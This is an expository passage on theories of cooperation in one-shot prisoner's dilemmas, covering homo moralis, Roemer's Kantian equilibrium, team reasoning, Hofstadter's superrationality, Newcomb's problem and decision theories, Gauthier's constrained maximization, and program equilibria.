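Alger and Weibull wanted to know which preferences would survive evolution. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and each acts on their own preferences without knowing the other's. People with higher actual payoffs pass on their preferences more often. The outcome depends largely on whether people with the same preferences tend to meet each other, which is called assortative matching. Suppose everyone defects and a few cooperators appear. If pairs form at random, the cooperators nearly always meet defectors and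 average close to 0, while the defectors get 1. But if half of the cooperators' partners are fellow cooperators, the cooperators average 1.5, and their numbers grow.

Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index *σ*, which is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if people meet only their own kind. Two siblings who each copy the preferences of a randomly chosen parent copy the same parent half the time, which gives an index of 1/2. A rare newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *σ* and an established member otherwise, so the newcomer's average payoff is (1 − *σ*) times the payoff against an established member plus *σ* times the payoff against someone acting the same way. This is homo moralis's formula with *k* = *σ*. If the established members already maximize it, newcomers who behave differently cannot do better.

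The stable degree of morality therefore equals the index of assortativity, and Alger and Weibull (2013) report the same result in the published version of *Homo Moralis*. The theorem has some technical conditions, such as that the established players have a single best reply, but the assumption about matching matters more for strangers who meet once. If they meet at random, the index is zero and evolution favours the selfish player. The theorem explains how morality could spread among people who mostly meet others like themselves, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

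### Different preferences or a different procedure

Homo moralis with *k* = 1 makes the same choice as Roemer's Kantian in the base game and on the lake, but for a different reason. Homo moralis makes a best reply according to unusual preferences, whereas Roemer's Kantian has ordinary preferences but chooses in an unusual way. Applied to an AI agent, Alger and Weibull's approach changes its goals, and Roemer's changes its decision procedure.

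Roemer thinks that economists are too quick to explain cooperation by adding new preferences, such as a taste for fairness or the "warm glow" of having helped. He felt that glow after teaching his daughter the quadratic formula, but he didn't teach her in order to feel it. He concedes that in a symmetric game, players who each wanted to maximize everyone's total payoff could reach the Kantian outcome by making best replies. When the players are unequal, he knows of no simple change of preferences that would make best replies lead to that outcome.

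Even in a symmetric game, the two accounts predict different behaviour towards outsiders. An altruist on the lake, who cares only about the total payoff, chooses whatever effort brings the total effort to 6. If the altruist meets a best-replier, their efforts are best replies to each other only when the altruist fishes at 0 and the best-replier at 6. The altruist then earns nothing and the best-replier earns 36. A Kantian who meets a best-replier still fishes at 3 and earns 13.5.

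Because of this difference, only Roemer's account contradicts Binmore's case for defecting. Binmore could accept that homo moralis with a high *k* should cooperate, since that player's payoffs no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. Roemer's Kantian has the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs and still chooses the dominated action.

### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold have developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" The player looks for the combination of actions that best serves the group's aim and does their part in it. In the base game, if the aim is the highest total payoff, that combination is mutual cooperation. In the previous section's game, where one equilibrium gives each player 2 and the other gives each player 1, a team reasoner and a Kantian both choose the action that leads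 to the better equilibrium.

Team reasoning and Kantian reasoning diverge when the best outcome requires the players to take different actions. In the version of the base game that pays a lone defector 7, the total is highest when one player cooperates and the other defects. A team could average 3.5 each by taking turns defecting or tossing a coin to decide who defects, but Kantians who randomize separately would average only about 3.08. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* therefore treats Kantian equilibria as a proper subset of team-reasoning equilibria.

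That flexibility requires the team to have an aim and a way of assigning the parts. If the aim is the highest total, one member may have to accept 0 so that another can have 7. Roemer's players don't need a group aim, because each asks only what they themselves would get. Team reasoners also need an account of when to think as a team, and theorists differ on this. Two strangers who meet once may have no reason to think of themselves as a team.

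### Exploitation and trust

Roemer responds to the problem of exploitation by arguing that people should ask the Kantian question when they have grounds for trust, which may come from past dealings with a partner or from the customs of a society. He admits that without such grounds his argument doesn't apply: "Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of the truly one-shot game." So he wouldn't call it irrational to defect against a complete stranger in the base game, though he would say that few real encounters are so isolated.

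On his account, many people are conditional Kantians. They recycle, for example, if they see that a large enough share of their neighbours do, and that threshold varies from person to person. He uses recycling because often nobody checks or punishes those who don't do it, so fear of punishment can't explain it. But cooperation among conditional Kantians is fragile. If a few workers cross the picket line in a strike, the number of strikers may fall below what some others require, and when those others go back to work, more may follow.

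Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, look for a way to protect Kantians without having them switch to best replies. Suppose two people each gain 2 for every unit that either contributes, and contributing *x* units costs *x*²/2. The best reply is always 2 units, so two best-repliers get 6 each, while two Kantians contribute 4 units each and get 8 each. If a Kantian meets a best-replier and considers scaling both people's whole contributions by the same factor, the Kantian gives about 3.24 units and gets 5.24, while the best-replier gets 8.47. If the Kantian instead considers scaling only what each person gives above 2 units, the best-replier's part stays at zero under any scaling. The Kantian then gains nothing by giving more than 2, and both get 6.

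So Kantians who measure contributions from the Nash level can't do worse than best-repliers in this game, and they still get 8 with each other. But a Kantian gives 4 units to another Kantian and 2 to a best-replier, so it has to know which it has met. Players in their model can observe each other's type, but two strangers can't. A Kantian who wrongly expected another Kantian would give 4 and get only 4, while the best-replier would get 10.

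Roemer has also argued that Kantians drive best-repliers to extinction when evolution takes place in games of pure coordination, where the players have no conflict of interest. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, used an explicit model of evolution and found that this doesn't always happen. Even if it did, the result would not carry over to social dilemmas, because players in coordination games have no temptation to defect.

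Another objection is that Kantians engage in magical thinking. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* reports the philosopher Jon Elster's complaint that they act as if they could influence things outside their control. This complaint is fair against a player who cooperates to make the other player cooperate, but not against one who treats the question as a test of what is right, as Roemer's recyclers do. The second kind of player, though, needs a reason to do what is right when it lowers their own payoff. The prospect of getting 3 instead of 1 can't be that reason, because the player's own cooperation doesn't guarantee it.

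### What counts as the same action

A player who asks what would happen if everyone did the same needs a way to describe the actions that settles what counts as "the same". Suppose a phone call drops, and the line will be busy if both people call back. If the options are "call" and "wait", they fail to reconnect whenever both choose the same one. If the options are "call if you made the original call" and "call if you didn't", they reconnect whenever both choose the same one. Each person still either calls or waits, but only the second description gives the Kantian a useful answer.

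In *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020), Itai Sher explained what this implies for Roemer's moral claims. Relabeling the actions in a game can change its Kantian equilibria but not its Nash equilibria. If universalizing is supposed to identify the right action, the result shouldn't depend on whether we describe people as giving money or keeping it. According to Sloev and Lianos, Roemer agreed that defining sameness is fundamental, and insisted that Kantian reasoning presupposes symmetry. That reply works for the base game, where the players' positions are identical and "cooperate" is a natural description. It doesn't settle the case of unequal contributors, where the richer one can appeal to symmetry in what people give up and the poorer one to symmetry in what they keep.

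Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that in a broad class of games, any efficient outcome in which everyone takes part becomes a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if one chooses the right minimum for each player and scales only what lies above it. In the example with 12 and 18, if the first 6 units of the richer person's contribution count as the minimum, contributions of 4.5 and 10.5 pass the test, although the test on whole contributions allowed only 6 and 9. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because a society can decide separately which efficient outcome is fairest. But it is a serious weakness for anyone using the Kantian standard to judge a choice. The standard can reject waste, but with unequal players it can't determine how much each should contribute to avoid it unless somebody has already fixed the minimums.

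Kantians who agree on the description may still do badly. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* gives a symmetric game with three actions, two of which tie as the best common action: each player gets 5 if both choose the same one. If one Kantian picks the first and the other picks the second, they get 1 and 2, the worst result in the table. Two best-repliers would both take the third action and get 4 each. The paper also proves that finding the best common way to randomize is computationally intractable in general, even in two-player symmetric games.

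### Whether this is Kant's ethics

Under Kant's principle, people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the policy behind an action, such as "I will break my word whenever it pays". Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees objected that Roemer's theory specifies which action players should take, while Kant's principle concerns the maxims behind their actions. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (Roemer 2020), Roemer presumes that they are right. He also admits that he was ambiguous about whether his approach is moral or, in some situations, rational. He had described cooperating in this way as "not irrational", which is a weaker claim than saying that reason requires it.

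Roemer's player also chooses the common action that brings that player the most, whereas Kant did not make self-interest the test of a moral law. This difference doesn't affect the efficiency theorem, which needs only the definition, but it does affect how much moral weight the standard has. Roemer shows that in his simple economies, some form of Kantian reasoning can make only three kinds of division of output efficient: in proportion to effort, equal, or a mixture of the two. People have long regarded proportional and equal division as fair, so he takes this result to support Kantian optimization as the right way to think about morality. But a rule for dividing output can be fair even when the starting positions are not, and the person who began with 12 and ended up worse off could object on that ground.

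The distinction between actions and maxims also affects payoffs. "Cooperate" is an action, and a player who takes it against a defector in the base game gets 0. A maxim can include a condition, such as "cooperate with those who act on this maxim, and defect against everyone else". Players who adopted that maxim and could recognize one another would each get 3 when they met, and a defector who met one of them would get 1 instead of 5.

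## The superrational standard and reasoning from similarity

Two strangers who meet once usually can't tell whether they share a maxim. Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas* that they can cooperate anyway if each knows that the other is rational. He first published the argument in a *Scientific American* column in June 1983, and he called players who follow it superrational.

### The argument step by step

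1. The players face the same problem, and each decides by reasoning alone.
2. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so if reasoning yields an answer, every rational player will reach that answer.
3. Every player knows this about the others, knows that the others know it, and so on.
4. Therefore either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
5. Each player gets more if everyone cooperates.
6. Therefore each player should cooperate.

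Hofstadter supports the second step with an example of long division. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Before she finishes, the girl can be sure that the boy will also write down the right answer, whatever it is.

Most of the disagreement is about the last step. A defender of the Nash standard can accept that all rational players reach the same answer but hold that this answer is to defect, because defection dominates. To get from step 4 to step 6, a player must decide by comparing the two matching outcomes, 3 each and 1 each, and ignore the comparisons that favour defection. Hofstadter concedes that "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" is misleading, since pupils who work out 507 divided by 13 don't choose the answer. He prefers to say that if reasoning guides one player to cooperate, it will guide everyone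 to cooperate. He acknowledges that the same is true of defecting, and calls his solution "a benign circle of logic". The circle is benign only if the players have some reason to start from cooperation rather than defection.

### What his friends did

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked them to play the game. Each was to send him a C or a D, which would count as their move in the base game against each of the other nineteen. The magazine would pay the payoffs in dollars, so everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to get as much money for themselves as they could, not to care whether they beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

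Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a justification for cooperating and didn't find one, since his choice would not affect anybody else's. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. None of the cooperators gave the argument Hofstadter had hoped for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting, Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

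Scott Buresh came close. He assumed that everyone else went through the same mental process, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate. Then he calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much, and defected. He treated his first inclinations as evidence of what the others would do, but didn't consider that they would also make the calculation that led him to defect.

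The result doesn't refute the argument, because the third step was false of this group. Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph stressing that all the players were rational and knew this about one another. But the result does show how hard the argument's conditions are for real people to meet, even clever people with a mutual friend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins do cooperate more than strangers in prisoner's dilemmas, but nobody seems to think they do so because of this reasoning.

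### When the common answer is to roll a die

In some games, no definite action gives a good result if everyone takes it. In the Platonia dilemma, also from the June column, a trillionaire writes to twenty people and gives them 48 hours to reply. If exactly one replies, that person gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The twenty can't communicate or agree to share the prize.

A reply costs nothing and might win, so replying weakly dominates staying silent. Twenty people who follow that reasoning all reply and get nothing, and twenty people who all stay silent also get nothing. Hofstadter's superrational players therefore choose a common probability. If each replies with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one reply is

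20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹,

which is highest at *p* = 1/20. Each player should roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one chosen number comes up. There is then about a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins, and each player's own chance is a little under 2 per cent.

A player who rolls the wrong number is strongly tempted to send a telegram anyway. If the other nineteen keep to the plan, there is a 38 per cent chance that none of them sends one, and the player's telegram would then win a billion dollars. Hofstadter answers that someone who would send it never really decided to abide by the die. That may be right about what deciding means, but a player who has just lost the roll could still ask why they should go through with the decision. The superrational answer is that the other losers are asking the same thing, and if they all send telegrams, nobody wins.

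Hofstadter also ran a lottery for his readers, who could enter as many times as they liked for a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about it. In that case, each should have entered once with a probability of about 1 in 6,667. More than 2,000 people responded, of whom 1,133 asked for a single entry, and many of these congratulated themselves on cooperating. But 14 people each asked for a googolplex of entries, a number with more digits than anyone could write out, and this was enough to reduce the prize to effectively nothing.

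Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, turn the idea into a general solution for symmetric games. In a co-action equilibrium, each player picks the probability that gives the highest expected payoff if everyone picks the same one. If both players in the base game cooperate with probability *p*, each expects

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

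This expected payoff keeps rising from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, so both players cooperate with certainty. They would start to randomize only if a lone defector got more than 6, twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. At 7, they would cooperate with probability 5/6, as Roemer's Kantians do. Sasidevan and Sinha contrast this with Hofstadter's account, in which they say players always take the same action. But Hofstadter had let his players use dice and had derived the same formula for the base game.

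Defenders of the superrational standard think the Nash standard is inconsistent, because it assumes that players know each other to be equally rational but tests each choice by imagining that only one player changes their choice. This overstates the problem. A theorist can ask whether a player would gain by changing alone without expecting any rational player to do so.

The idea also applies to groups in which only some players are alike. Players who regard each other as alike choose as a cluster and take the choices of other clusters as given. In the public goods game with four players, each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. If two similar players each put in a unit, each gets back only 0.8, so they should keep their money. Three similar players would each get back 1.2, so they should contribute everything even if the fourth contributes nothing.

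### Newcomb's problem

The writer Martin Gardner, one of the friends who defected, told Hofstadter that the game was like Newcomb's paradox, in which you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted you would take it alone, and has left it empty if they predicted you would take both. People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who favour taking both reply that the money is already there or not, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

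Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, shows that the two puzzles have the same structure. He imagines two prisoners who may each take $1,000, and each of whom gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Taking the thousand is defecting, which gives a prisoner an extra $1,000 whatever the other does and cannot affect whether he gets the million. The only apparent difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another prisoner's choice rather than on a prediction.

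He then removes that difference. A predictor could work by building a replica of you, putting it in the same situation and watching what it does. Your problem would be the same if the million depended directly on the replica's choice, without anyone forming a prediction. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer, or something much less exact. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, the other prisoner, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

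With Lewis's payoffs, declining the thousand has the higher expected value once you are more than 50.05 per cent confident, on average, that you and the other prisoner will choose alike, so the other prisoner doesn't have to be a good replica. Lewis still thinks it is rational to take the thousand, however alike the prisoners are. Fourny (2017) likewise links taking both boxes with Nash's approach to games, but develops a theory based on taking one.

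Theories of the second kind can also apply to players in different positions, for whom "the same choice" has no obvious meaning. One procedure starts from the outcome in which both players guard against the worst case, then discards every outcome that isn't a Pareto improvement on it. In the trust game from the first section, the first player guards against the worst case by holding back and the second does so by keeping everything, which gives them 4 each. The only Pareto improvement is for the first to invest and the second to share, which gives them 10 each.

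### Three decision theories

Newcomb's problem divides decision theorists over which connections between a choice and the rest of the world should count. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes three positions. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause. In evidential decision theory, it considers everything its act would be evidence of. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, it considers what would be different if the algorithm behind its decision gave a different output. That includes the choices of anyone else who uses the same algorithm.

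A causal reasoner in the base game follows the Nash standard and defects, even against an exact copy of itself. If it is sure that both will defect, it expects to get 1 and thinks it would get 0 by cooperating.

Suppose instead that the other player matches one's choice with probability *r*, whatever that choice is. An evidential reasoner expects 3*r* from cooperating and 5(1 − *r*) + *r* = 5 − 4*r* from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3*r* > 5 − 4*r*, or when *r* is greater than 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

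| Probability of a match | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The threshold is far higher than with Lewis's payoffs because his prisoners risk losing a million to gain a thousand, while the gains from defecting in the base game are about as large as the gain from mutual cooperation. The probability of a match may also depend on one's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula for this case. In the base game, it favours cooperating when three times the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator, plus four times the chance that a defector meets a defector, is more than 5. Among Hofstadter's friends, those chances were 5/19 and 13/19, so the weighted sum was about 3.5.

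The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept on such conditional probabilities. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated, and each player takes only actions that have the highest expected payoff given what those actions indicate about the other player's choice. Mutual cooperation in the base game is a dependency equilibrium if each player would take their own defection as a sign that the other had defected too. Mutual defection is also one if neither player would take their own cooperation as a sign that the other had cooperated. So is a mixture in which each player cooperates half the time and their choices match 5/7 of the time, since both actions then have an expected payoff of about 2.14. The concept therefore allows cooperation without requiring it, whereas a co-action equilibrium requires it by assuming from the start that the choices will match.

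A functional reasoner who faces an exact copy compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Facing a player with an unrelated algorithm, it reasons like a causal theorist and defects. Suppose it isn't sure which it faces. It thinks the other player uses the same algorithm with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *p* whatever the reasoner does. Cooperating gains 2 in the first case and, as under the Nash standard, loses 1 + *p* in the second, so it is better when 2*s* is greater than (1 − *s*)(1 + *p*). The threshold for *s* is 1/3 if unrelated players always defect and 1/2 if they always cooperate. The same arithmetic gave the same thresholds for homo moralis in the previous section, but there *k* stood for how much a player cares about doing what would be good if both did it, while *s* is a guess about how the other player works.

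### How this differs from the Kantian standard

Superrational players and Roemer's Kantians reach different answers when the other player is unlike them. Superrational players cooperate because they believe the other player reasons as they do, and they lose that reason if the belief is false. A superrational player who learns that the other has defected compares a payoff of 1 for defecting with 0 for cooperating, and defects too. A Kantian can ask which action they would want both players to take even when facing a known defector, and the answer is still to cooperate, though Roemer advises people to ask this only where they have grounds for trust.

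Under the Kantian standard, a critic can fault an agent for defecting against any player, but under the superrational standard the critic has to show that the agent had good reason to expect the other player to choose as it did. Two copies of one AI model are the obvious case where an agent might have such a reason, although experiments are needed to find out whether copies really choose alike.

Beliefs about similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Universal restraint is a Nash equilibrium, so the players don't need superrationality to justify it, yet Wolf said he would press without a qualm. If each of the other nineteen has an independent 12 per cent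 chance of pressing, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that none of them will, so holding back is worth about $88 on average, less than the $100 from pressing.

A player who notices a slight hesitation in themselves infers that the others are hesitating too. Pressing then looks safer, so everyone hesitates more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever players are more prone to it.

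### The fallacy of the twins

Binmore, who defended defection as a near tautology, calls superrational reasoning the fallacy of the twins. Alice reasons that she and Bob are both rational and will choose alike. Since she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, she concludes that she should cooperate. Binmore objects that she has assumed Bob will copy her whatever she does. If Bob is rational and one of the two choices is irrational, he won't make the irrational choice just because she has.

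This is a good objection to the claim that rationality alone guarantees a match. Two good mathematicians will agree on a sum, but if one made a slip, the other wouldn't necessarily make it too. However, the objection doesn't show which choice is irrational, and a superrational player would say defection is. It also doesn't apply to copies, which are likely to share their mistakes as well as their sound reasoning. Lewis notes that partners may be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

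Binmore also argues that if something does make Alice's and Bob's choices match, they aren't choosing independently, so they aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma. Twins whose genes fix their behaviour are in effect a single player. But choices can be causally independent without being statistically independent. Two copies in separate rooms can't affect each other's choices, yet those choices may still be strongly correlated. Lewis agrees with Binmore that one should defect, but he still calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

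His own reason for defecting is that correlation isn't influence. In a standard example, a gene causes both a fondness for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up cigarettes would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it wouldn't protect anyone from cancer. To a causal theorist, cooperating with a copy to make the copy more likely to cooperate is the same mistake.

Leslie (1991) thinks that the comparison fails for a perfect double. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which a double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he can throw a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. He doesn't cause the other bird's death, but he "quasi-causes" it, which he considers just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. A player facing such a double can't get the 5 for defecting alone, so it seems odd to defect in order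 to get it.

Causal theorists can reply that a guarantee of matching is not control over the partner's choice, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept. Leslie's point also weakens quickly as the resemblance becomes less exact. Someone whose partner matches them 80 per cent of the time can't guarantee the partner's cooperation by cooperating, and has only the evidential argument for doing so.

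### Whether deliberation breaks the symmetry

Suppose a player follows the superrational argument, concludes that both will cooperate, and then notices that defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. If only one player has this second thought, the two are no longer alike. Hofstadter answers that the other player will have it too. He imagines a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. You have written 49, but you check your work and change it to 39. You now think the envelopes contained 39 all along, since your correction didn't change them. In the same way, a player who is drawn to defecting should conclude that the other is too, and can no longer hope to exploit a cooperator.

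He makes the same point with a story about two friends with the same taste in music. You want to go to one concert and have your friend Jane tell you about another on the same evening. The more alike you are, the more useful her report would be, but the less likely she is to go to the other concert. A player who wants to defect while a twin cooperates has the same problem.

The reply works only if the players reason alike through the final step. Buresh assumed that the others shared his inclinations, but then reasoned one step further than he expected them to. Two people can easily stop at different steps, but two copies of a program must stop at the same one if they get the same input and use no randomness.

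What players know about themselves can also weaken the evidence. Suppose that Scots cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the English 10 per cent, and that two players come from the same country. Their choices will match 82 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of 5/7. An evidential reasoner who didn't know which country it was would cooperate. But a player who knows that both are Scottish already expects the other to cooperate with a probability of 90 per cent, and their own choice gives no further evidence. They expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. So the *r* in the formula has to be the probability of a match given everything the player knows when choosing. A high rate of matching among similar pairs isn't enough to establish it.

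### Objections to functional decision theory

Functional decision theory seems to avoid this difficulty, because a shared algorithm is a closer link than a shared nationality. But it is hard to define what an agent following the theory should imagine. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), points out that an algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the algorithm in fact outputs "defect", then supposing that it outputs "cooperate" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions only to show that they lead to contradictions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, reasoning this way would imply both that the copy cooperates and that it defects. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of such suppositions and list finding one as an open problem. Schwarz wonders why they don't have the agent suppose instead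 that it is the kind of agent that cooperates, which involves no impossibility.

MacAskill, also a philosopher, doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may compute the negative of each answer, or it may do the same sums as ours in a place where people use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. The physical process doesn't determine which. This is less worrying for two copies of one program with the same input than for two AI models that different companies have trained. In the second case, a functional reasoner would need some way to decide how much similarity is enough, and a tiny difference could switch the answer from cooperating to defecting.

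He also objects that the theory gives the wrong answer in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might beat chance just by knowing whether you are Scottish or English. Such a predictor isn't running your algorithm, so a functional reasoner would take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a main reason to adopt the theory.

In MacAskill's most striking case, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. You can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again. A functional reasoner takes the left box, because if its algorithm output "left", the predictor would have foreseen this and would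 not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks that no theory should recommend choosing a certain and horrible loss. A defender can answer that agents disposed to take the left box almost always save $100 and almost never burn. That is a reason to want the disposition before the prediction is made, but it is much less persuasive once you are looking at the bomb.

Players in the base game never see each other's choices before making their own, so the bomb case doesn't directly undermine cooperation with a copy. It does bear on the claim that functional reasoners do better than causal ones. Two functional reasoners who meet as copies get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Schwarz replies that success depends on what one compares, because whatever the other player has done, a player gets more by defecting. Even over a lifetime, functional reasoners can do worse. He imagines someone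 who knows that having children would make them miserable, but also believes that their father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory advised against having children, this person would probably not exist, so they have a child and are miserable.

Schwarz accepts that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lives if they followed functional decision theory. But if he had to design a successful agent, he would build a causal reasoner that cares about others. Such an agent cooperates in the base game because of its goals, so it doesn't need a new decision procedure or any view about whether the other player is a copy. An agent that valued the other player's payoff as much as its own would cooperate even with a known defector and get 0, whereas a functional reasoner would defect against any player whose choice was unrelated to its own algorithm.

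## Cooperating only with those who cooperate

The philosopher David Gauthier thought a selfish player could have good reason to cooperate with another selfish player, even if the two don't reason alike. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the highest payoff. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. In the base game, two constrained maximizers who recognize each other get 3 each, while a straightforward maximizer gets only 1 against anyone who recognizes it.

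### When the disposition pays

Nobody reads other people perfectly, so Gauthier asked how well people must do it for constrained maximization to be rational. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for another constrained one and cooperates, while the straightforward maximizer recognizes it and defects. In every other case both players defect and get 1. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

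A constrained maximizer gains 2 over this baseline when it meets its own kind and they recognize each other, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. It therefore expects

1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer gains 4 when it fools a constrained one, so it expects 1 + 4*rq*. The constrained maximizer does better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed 2.5 for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. With *p* at 60 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, a constrained maximizer expects 1.5 and a straightforward one 1.4. If *q* rises to 30 per cent, the constrained maximizer does worse, expecting 1.45 against 1.6. The required ratio is higher when constrained maximizers are rare.

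| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio that *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.06 |

Gauthier states the condition for any payoffs, scaled so that a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If mutual cooperation is worth *c* and mutual defection is worth *d*, the ratio must exceed (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/(*r*(*c* − *d*)). Dividing the base-game payoffs by 5 gives *c* = 3/5 and *d* = 1/5, which leads to the same condition as above.

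The formula leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another and cooperates, but the other misjudges it and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improves the argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation. In the base game, such exploitation helps constrained maximizers on average, because its payoffs of 5 and 0 add up to more than the 1 and 1 from mutual defection.

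Franssen argues that the argument is still defective because it works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. When *p*/*q* is 3, for example, a person does better as a constrained maximizer than as a straightforward one only if more than a third of the population already practises constrained maximization. A population of defectors will therefore stay as it is.

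### A rational disposition and an irrational act

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate only with those who cooperate, because it brings the highest utility one can attain in practice. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The second step is open to doubt. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Taking the drug is rational because it makes the robber's threats useless, but the man's actions under its influence are still irrational.

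Suppose that Alice and Bob are constrained maximizers, that they have recognized each other, and that Bob has already made an irrevocable decision to cooperate. Alice's disposition has won Bob's cooperation, and she now gets 5 if she defects and 3 if she cooperates. Gauthier would say that cooperating is still rational because it expresses a rational disposition, but a critic can reply that she would do best to drop the disposition now. If she could drop it, a perceptive Bob would have foreseen this and defected. Gauthier's argument therefore works best for agents who can't drop a disposition once it has won the other's cooperation.

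### Danielson's programs

A computer program can be such an agent. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated the prisoner's dilemma as a design problem, asking which program would do well against a variety of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his successful programs approximates constrained maximization. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when it must do so to get the other program's cooperation, so it exploits any program that would cooperate regardless. The table gives the row program's payoff in the base game.

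| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer and gets 2 more against an unconditional cooperator. This is a problem for Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from self-interest, because anyone who adopted constrained maximization out of self-interest should switch to a disposition that exploits the most trusting players. Once no unconditional cooperators remain, the reciprocal cooperator and the constrained maximizer do equally well.

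Danielson also had to deal with programs that never reach a decision. Suppose two programs each run the other to find out what it will do. The first is meant to copy the second's move, and the second is meant to do the opposite of the first's. No pair of moves satisfies both, and they may run each other forever. The two programs Danielson wrote can cooperate with their own copies, but he could not make his constrained maximizer work with every possible opponent.

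### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, turned this idea into an equilibrium concept in 2004. In his version of a game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the other's text before picking a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

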